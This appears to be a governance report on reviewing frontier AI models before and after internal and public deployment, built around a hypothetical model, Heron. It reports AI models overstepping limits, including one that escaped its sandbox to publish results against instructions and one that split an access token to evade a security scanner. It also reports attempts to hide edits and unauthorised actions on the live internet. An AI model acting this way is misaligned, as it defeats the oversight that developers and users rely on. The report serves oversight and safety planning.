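In one case, OpenAI had the model attempt a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company told the model to post its results only on its internal Slack, but under the challenge's instructions, entrants were to submit them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

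In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a code that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so a monitor has to examine the whole session.

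OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had missed this behaviour, even though the company was already limiting and monitoring access. It withdrew the model from staff, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions. It also built a monitor that tracks the entire session and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

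OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. It did no harm, partly by luck, because it timed out before it ran.

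OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention. It concludes that gradual deployment works. No fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should start small, watch closely, pause when something goes wrong and use each failure to improve the tests.

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for the pause and for its candour but thinks the main problem remained, because the model still put finishing its task ahead of its instructions and OpenAI had mostly become better at catching it. On this view, a developer that patches one failure after another will eventually have a model that can get around the patches. Mowshowitz also doubts that forgetting instructions was the real cause, since the model had openly explained that it was evading the scanner.

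OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how often the model tried to get round a restriction before and after the changes. If the model made 50 attempts in 10,000 tasks before the pause and now makes 5, the training has probably improved its behaviour, although it may also have learned to hide some attempts. If it still makes 50 and the monitor stops 48, the critics are right that the cause remains. OpenAI did not publish these figures. It reported that better results on the new tests were associated with safer behaviour in use, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how much the model improved.

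The day after OpenAI published its account, it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which came from evaluations it had not monitored. By the time of the attack, the long-running model was already back in use with its new monitor. The pause had improved one use of OpenAI's models while a similar danger continued in another, which supports the critics' concern about fixing failures one at a time.

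### What the law requires

Californian law treats internal use as a risk in its own right. The state's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, contains these requirements for large developers:

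| Subject | Duty |
|---|---|
| Decision to use a model | Publish and follow a framework that describes how the developer reviews risk assessments and protections before it uses a model extensively inside the company |
| Risks from internal use | Describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including a model that gets round oversight |
| Regular reports | Send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
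| Serious incidents | Report them within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The law does not require state approval for internal use or specify any tests. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so internal use alone does not trigger the public report required for a release. The summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer could therefore comply while outsiders learned very little about a model like Model 2.

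The duty to follow the published framework is useful to a reviewer. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the Attorney General can enforce the law through civil penalties, so if Heron's developer writes an internal review gate into its framework, skipping the gate could become a legal matter as well as a broken promise. But a cautious lawyer may advise the company to describe the gate vaguely.

Many worrying incidents may not need reporting. Deception is reportable if a model uses it to defeat the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it, and if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mythos Preview's attempts to hide its edits seem to meet the first condition but probably not the second, since Anthropic judged the overall risk very low.

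New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments on both sides of whether, and how far, the European Union's AI Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally, and treats the question as open. A developer with staff in Europe would be wise to assume that the Act might apply.

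### A procedure for Heron

Heron's developer can spend one day testing the model if it has rehearsed the tests on an earlier checkpoint. It should start the long sessions first. If it runs 500 at once for 20 hours each, it will have 10,000 hours of work to examine by the end of the day. It should run these sessions on copies of the company's systems, where a mistake cannot spread.

Each session should contain an obstacle. Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access a task needed, or when an outage or a bug stopped it from finishing. So some of Heron's tasks should require a permission it does not have, and others should rely on a broken tool. Another test, based on the OpenAI case, could use a web page containing an instruction to publish something Heron's user has told it to keep private. In each case, Heron should stop and report the problem.

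The security team can spend the same day trying to get Heron to steal weights and keys. It should also test the monitor by planting known bad sessions in ordinary traffic and counting how many reach a person. When Anthropic planted five such sessions in a day's traffic, its second filter forwarded four.

A good result should earn Heron only limited access. The stages below use invented figures:

| Stage | What Heron may do | What the developer needs before the next stage |
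|---|---|---|
| First week | Work for 20 volunteers on copies of code, with no internet access and no staff credentials | Someone has read every flagged session and 100 others chosen at random |
| Next three weeks | Work for 200 staff and propose changes to real code, which a person must approve | Someone has explained every attempt to get round a restriction, and the monitor has caught the planted sessions |
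| After a month | Carry out long tasks alone in a sandbox, with a monitor that can stop them | The head of safety renews permission every 30 days |
| By separate approval | Work on its successor's training data, tests or monitoring | A person, or a model from a different family, checks the work |

The last stage needs separate approval because a mistake there may not become apparent until the next model is in use. The head of safety should make these decisions, since staff who have come to depend on Heron will not want to lose it. An OpenAI employee thought it was a good sign that the company withdrew its long-running model, because the model was "well loved".

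The logs should record every command, every file that Heron opens or changes, every credential it uses and every other agent it starts. They should also include attempts that a safeguard blocked, because otherwise nobody can tell whether Heron is behaving better or being blocked more often. Heron must not be able to edit the logs, and someone has to read them. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office criticises Anthropic over an evaluation incident in April 2026 that went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

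If Heron uses a credential that nobody gave it, the monitor should stop the session immediately and a security engineer should cancel the credential. In OpenAI's system, the user can choose to continue after an alert, but that user may badly want the task finished, so for a serious alert, Heron's developer should leave the choice to someone outside the project. If Heron hides an action, interferes with its monitor or affects a system outside the company, the head of safety should suspend all its work as an agent until someone has found the cause.

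Heron should also lose permission when its circumstances change, even if it has done nothing wrong. If logging fails, it should stop working. It should return to the first stage if it is updated to a new version or given a new tool, such as long-term memory, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. Before restoring access after an incident, the developer should compare how often Heron attempts the same kind of action before and after the repair, using tasks that were not used in its training.

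## Release, monitoring and when to review again

Heron loses permission to work inside the company when its circumstances change, and approval for public release should lapse in the same way. CRISP-DM's deployment phase is a useful starting point because it already requires a plan for monitoring the model and criteria for retiring it. All four of its tasks have counterparts at a frontier developer:

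| CRISP-DM task | The bank | A frontier developer | What a safety review adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan deployment | Decide how staff will get and use the forecasts | Decide who gets the model, in what order and with which safeguards | A safety claim for each group of users |
| Plan monitoring and maintenance | Track accuracy and decide when to retire the model | Look for misuse, bad behaviour and failed safeguards | A list of findings that reopen the approval |
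| Produce final report | Present the results | Write a system card | A deadline before the release decision |
| Review project | Ask those involved what went well or badly | Investigate incidents | The claim in the safety case that each incident disproved |

Monitoring needs the most change. The bank watches for falling accuracy, as in the monitoring phase of CRISP-ML(Q), but Heron could work perfectly for someone using it to attack a hospital. Chapman and colleagues do ask analysts what might change in the model's surroundings and what should happen if people can no longer use the model. Heron's developer can ask the same questions about its safety case.

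### What a release decision approves

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share a system card from June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. As with the later version 5.2, the public gets Fable with strong safeguards, while approved organisations get Mythos with looser ones. Each time, Anthropic approves a model together with certain safeguards and certain users, so a statement that "the model is safe to release" would be too vague for either form.

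Two findings from that summer suggest how much the safeguards matter. Anthropic describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. In a threat report, Anthropic (2026) examined cases of malicious use from December 2025 to August 2026 and found that all of them involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable 5 was available for only the last part of that period and monitoring detects only some misuse.

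The group using a model can also change without anyone noticing that the approval no longer fits. For example, contractors used Anthropic's models for 11 months without working biology filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and the outside vendors who screened them often did so poorly. The setting may have been reasonable for Anthropic's own staff, but it became dangerous when it applied to a much larger group.

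Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search could have missed something, but it is more worrying that Anthropic concluded similar gaps are now more likely to exist elsewhere.

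Heron's release sheet should therefore name each group of users and the safeguards that apply to it, and someone should check the logs to confirm that those safeguards are running. A separate entry for contractors might have exposed Anthropic's gap in the first week.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can start with a small group and widen access as evidence arrives. Suppose Heron's first customers make a million requests and the developer finds no serious failure. By the rule used for clean test results, the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million. If full release brings 50 million requests a day, there could still be up to 150 serious failures a day at that rate. If the monitor detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 300 a day.

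The first customers may also differ from later ones. Companies that apply for early access and give their names are unlikely to include many people who want to build a weapon. Staged release is therefore better at revealing accidents than misuse. The developer still needs its own testers to attack the filters before it opens Heron to everyone.

The developer also needs to be able to go back a stage. It should rehearse turning off a tool, a group of accounts or the whole model, and know which customers each shutdown would seriously affect. A hospital that relies on Heron may need a few days' notice or an older model to use in the meantime.

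### Open weights

None of this is possible once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can run a copy without the developer's filters or monitoring, and fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. If someone finds a new danger a year later, the developer can warn people and stop distributing the model, but the existing copies will keep working.

The safety case for open weights therefore has to rest almost entirely on what the model cannot do, even after fine-tuning and with tools that do not exist yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's current policy, Mowshowitz says open-weight models presumably cannot meet the policy's standard for known biological weapons. That seems right for a model that has crossed the threshold, because it can already give significant help and the developer cannot restrict or detect its use. A weaker model,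 or one trained on well-filtered data, might stay below the threshold, though an attacker with the right data can undo the filtering through cheap fine-tuning.

A developer that wants to publish Heron's weights could first offer the model through its own servers for several months, to learn how people misuse it while the developer can still respond. The decision to publish the weights should still require a higher standard of evidence than any earlier stage, because it is the only one that nobody can reverse.

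### How a safety case goes out of date

A model can become more dangerous after release even if its weights never change. A web search tool may supply knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data, and long-term memory may let an agent continue a plan that it would otherwise have forgotten. Customers may also connect the model to tools the developer has never seen, as the RobotCorp trial showed.

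Better prompting can have a similar effect. Users learn how to split up a hard task, run many attempts and pick the best one. Anthropic took account of this in its 2024 policy, which required it to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. If Heron scored just below a limit at release, the developer should expect users to get better results from it six months later.

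Fine-tuning changes the model. A developer that sells fine-tuning to customers keeps control of the weights but can no longer assume that each customer's version refuses the same requests as the original. It has to test the resulting models or screen the training data, preferably both.

Attackers may also find ways past a safeguard. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past its biological weapons classifiers, then compared their findings with those of an automated system it had built. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the aim was for the system to do at least as well as all the participants combined. The company, which made the comparison itself, recorded the goal as complete in October. Few developers could afford to have hundreds of people test a released safeguard every week, but an automated attacker can test it that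 often.

Attackers sometimes bypass the safeguard instead. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models for work outside their assignments. For about two weeks, they had access to Claude Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic blocked this access on the day it confirmed the problem. More thorough testing of the filters would not have found the flaw.

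The list of dangers can also grow. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended the company's rules and filters to new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. An earlier safety case showing that Heron's cyber filters were effective would not have covered this use, because nobody had tested for it.

Evidence from elsewhere can weaken a safety case even when the model, its users and its safeguards have not changed. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but was less certain of them. Anthropic used the new rating a few weeks later in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

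It helps if a safety case states its limits. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report relied mostly on evidence available by 20 August that year and covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so readers could see which models needed another argument. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview went further and included a section on observations that could change the company's assessment. Heron's developer could turn such a list into conditions for reopening the review by naming who watches for each observation.

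### Gates, triggers and calendars

CRISP-DM's reviews come at the end of phases. After release there are no more phases to finish, so a developer needs another way to decide when to look again. It can wait for certain events or set dates:

| Timing | When a review starts | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | A phase ends | The next step can wait for the answer | It misses changes between phases and after the last one |
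| Trigger | A listed event happens | The review can follow quickly | Someone has to notice the event and agree that it counts |
| Calendar | A date arrives | Nobody has to admit to a problem first | The danger may be months old by then |

The EU's code of practice combines all three. During development, a signatory runs lighter evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points it defines in advance. These points can depend on time, computing power, the stage of development, who has access or which tools the model gets. Before putting the model on the market, the signatory must carry out a full assessment, which means identifying the systemic risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and reducing them if they are not.

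After release, the signatory monitors the model. It must repeat the full assessment and update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples of such grounds include new tools, further training, changed uses, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. If the signatory makes a material change to the model, it must finish updating the report before customers get the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is due within a month.

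Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are legally binding. They began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other developers have to show it in some other way.

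This is the most complete timetable in any framework discussed here, and Heron's developer could adopt most of it unchanged. Its main weakness is the word "materially", because a developer in a hurry will tend to treat a new tool as a minor change. But the standard is whether the company had reasonable grounds, so a regulator can argue that it should have acted sooner.

### A dated example under Anthropic's rules

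Anthropic relies more on the calendar. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, and does not tie the reports to releases. Since July 2026, each report has described the situation as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. The August report, published on the 14th, covered events up to 15 July.

Two triggers fill part of the gap. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models already analysed.

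Suppose Heron's developer follows the second rule and gives staff access on 1 March:

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | Staff start using Heron |
| 20 | 21 March | The company determines that Heron poses significantly greater risks |
| 50 | 20 April | Last day to publish an analysis |

The 30-day period starts on day 20 because the company made its judgement that day. If it had reached the same judgement on the same evidence on day 60, the deadline would have been day 90. If it had never reached that judgement, it would not have to produce a separate analysis and might not have to cover Heron in its next Risk Report either.

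The rule does not restrict what staff do with Heron in the meantime, either. On day 49 they could still be using it to write tests for its successor without anyone outside the company knowing about the risk. If the developer released Heron publicly on day 42, the deadline for publishing the analysis would move forward to that day, provided the developer judged Heron significantly more capable than the models it had already analysed.

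The clock starts with a judgement because developers train many internal versions, most of them unremarkable, and a report on each would waste writers' and readers' time. A developer can avoid those unnecessary reports and still make delay harder. Heron's developer already has to decide, before staff get access, whether the model belongs in its next risk report. If it decides yes on day 0, the analysis is due by day 30. If it decides no, it should record why and look again after two weeks of monitored use, when it will know much more about how Heron behaves.

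### When outside reviewers arrive

Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outsider could not properly judge it. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report.

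Outsiders have reviewed parts of both reports anyway. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published on 8 May, 73 days after the February report, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than any in the report. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report in response, so the review was useful, but it came too late to affect decisions that had relied on the original.

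Reviews of the August report took about as long. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on 20 October, 67 days after the report. METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date and four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

The reviewers' freedom matters as well as their speed. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change. Anthropic promises reviewers more freedom in a full external review under its policy. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company. The policy also asks for their comments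 within 30 days.

The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, may use these terms. Anthropic has told investors that it met the threshold for automated research, but it could still conclude that no single model in the report crosses that threshold.

Anthropic has tried a faster kind of review, by one of its own models. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft report omitted or misrepresented anything. The review took 24 minutes. The model found the section on misalignment largely faithful to the record but in one place more reassuring than the evidence justified. It also objected that the company had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. A model should not be the only judge of a case about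 its own safety, and Mythos 5 itself pointed out this conflict of interest. But a quick check by a model before a release could give human reviewers useful questions.

### The dispute over periodic reports

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, a conditional commitment that tied a particular response to a particular level of ability. Periodic reports replaced much of its system of such commitments.

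One argument for the change, which GovAI gives as part of Anthropic's reasoning, is that conditional commitments discourage honesty. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means an expensive delay, the company has a strong reason to find that it has not. Writers have less reason to hide bad news in a report that can't cause such a delay.

GovAI also doubts that the old promise was as firm as it looked. A footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors were not meeting similar standards. The company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, used the footnote and insisted that the extra risk was small, or dropped the promise and explained why. GovAI's analysts were unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer the last option.

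The August report is good evidence for the argument about honesty. In it, Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap, admitted that its February report had not considered the contractors' platforms at all, and changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz had doubted the value of periodic reports, but concluded after reading this one that those doubts were wrong.

Critics reply that a candid report is of limited use if no decision depends on it. Before the August report, Mowshowitz had called the lack of a gate before deployment the policy's most important flaw. Anthropic promises to make a strong argument and judges for itself whether it has done so. Reports every three to six months are also slow for a company that releases a model about every two months. Mowshowitz accepted that the extra analyses for new models reduce this problem. He still wanted a commitment to keep a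 pause physically possible, since a company that never prepares to stop may not seriously consider stopping.

GovAI shares some of these concerns. A company that broke a promise to pause would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps regulators, but one that admits to a high risk in a report and defends the release anyway probably would not. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

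Thresholds can change under either system. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological weapons from models that "significantly help" certain attackers to models that can replace scarce experts. The August report stated that Anthropic's models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The same finding could have meant that the models had crossed the old threshold, although the new wording may describe the danger better.

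To encourage candour while ensuring that the report has consequences, a developer can have one group write it without deciding what follows from it, and require someone else to make a release decision that responds to its main findings. The writers would still have some incentive to hide bad news, because they would know that a bad finding could delay the release. Outside reviewers with full access could reduce that incentive further if they finished before the decision.

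Anthropic has since shown that it can stop without a rule that forces it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which the company's chief executive announced the pause, argues that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The pause is evidence that Anthropic is willing, but it does not answer the critics' worry about a less willing company, or about Anthropic under more commercial pressure. A pause on general release also does not necessarily stop staff from using newer models.

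### A timetable for Heron

Heron's developer needs dates as well as triggers because it may fail to notice an event. Nobody at Anthropic received an alert when the contractors' filters were off, since the same setting had disabled the logs. The rules below are invented:

| What starts a review | Deadline | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| The developer wants to add a tool, a group of users or a fine-tuning service | Before the change | Heron stays as it is |
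| Someone gets past the biology filter | First decision within 24 hours | Block the affected kind of request until a repair passes testing |
| Another developer reports a serious failure in a similar model | 14 days | Continue, unless the head of safety decides otherwise |
| A safeguard or its logging stops working | Immediately | Suspend the affected accounts |
| 90 days have passed since the last full review | Day 90 | If the review is late, accept no new customers |

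At the 90-day review, staff should send harmless test requests through every access route to Heron, including contractors' platforms, and confirm that the filters respond. They should also retest Heron with the best current tools and prompts, and compare its actual users with those listed on the release sheet.

A fixed date can lead to rushed tests. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams wanted to get better performance out of the model. It then lengthened the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushing. Six months is a long time between reviews when users keep finding new ways to use a model. Heron's head of safety could instead allow one extension of up to two weeks, with a written reason, and keep the 90-day interval for the next review.
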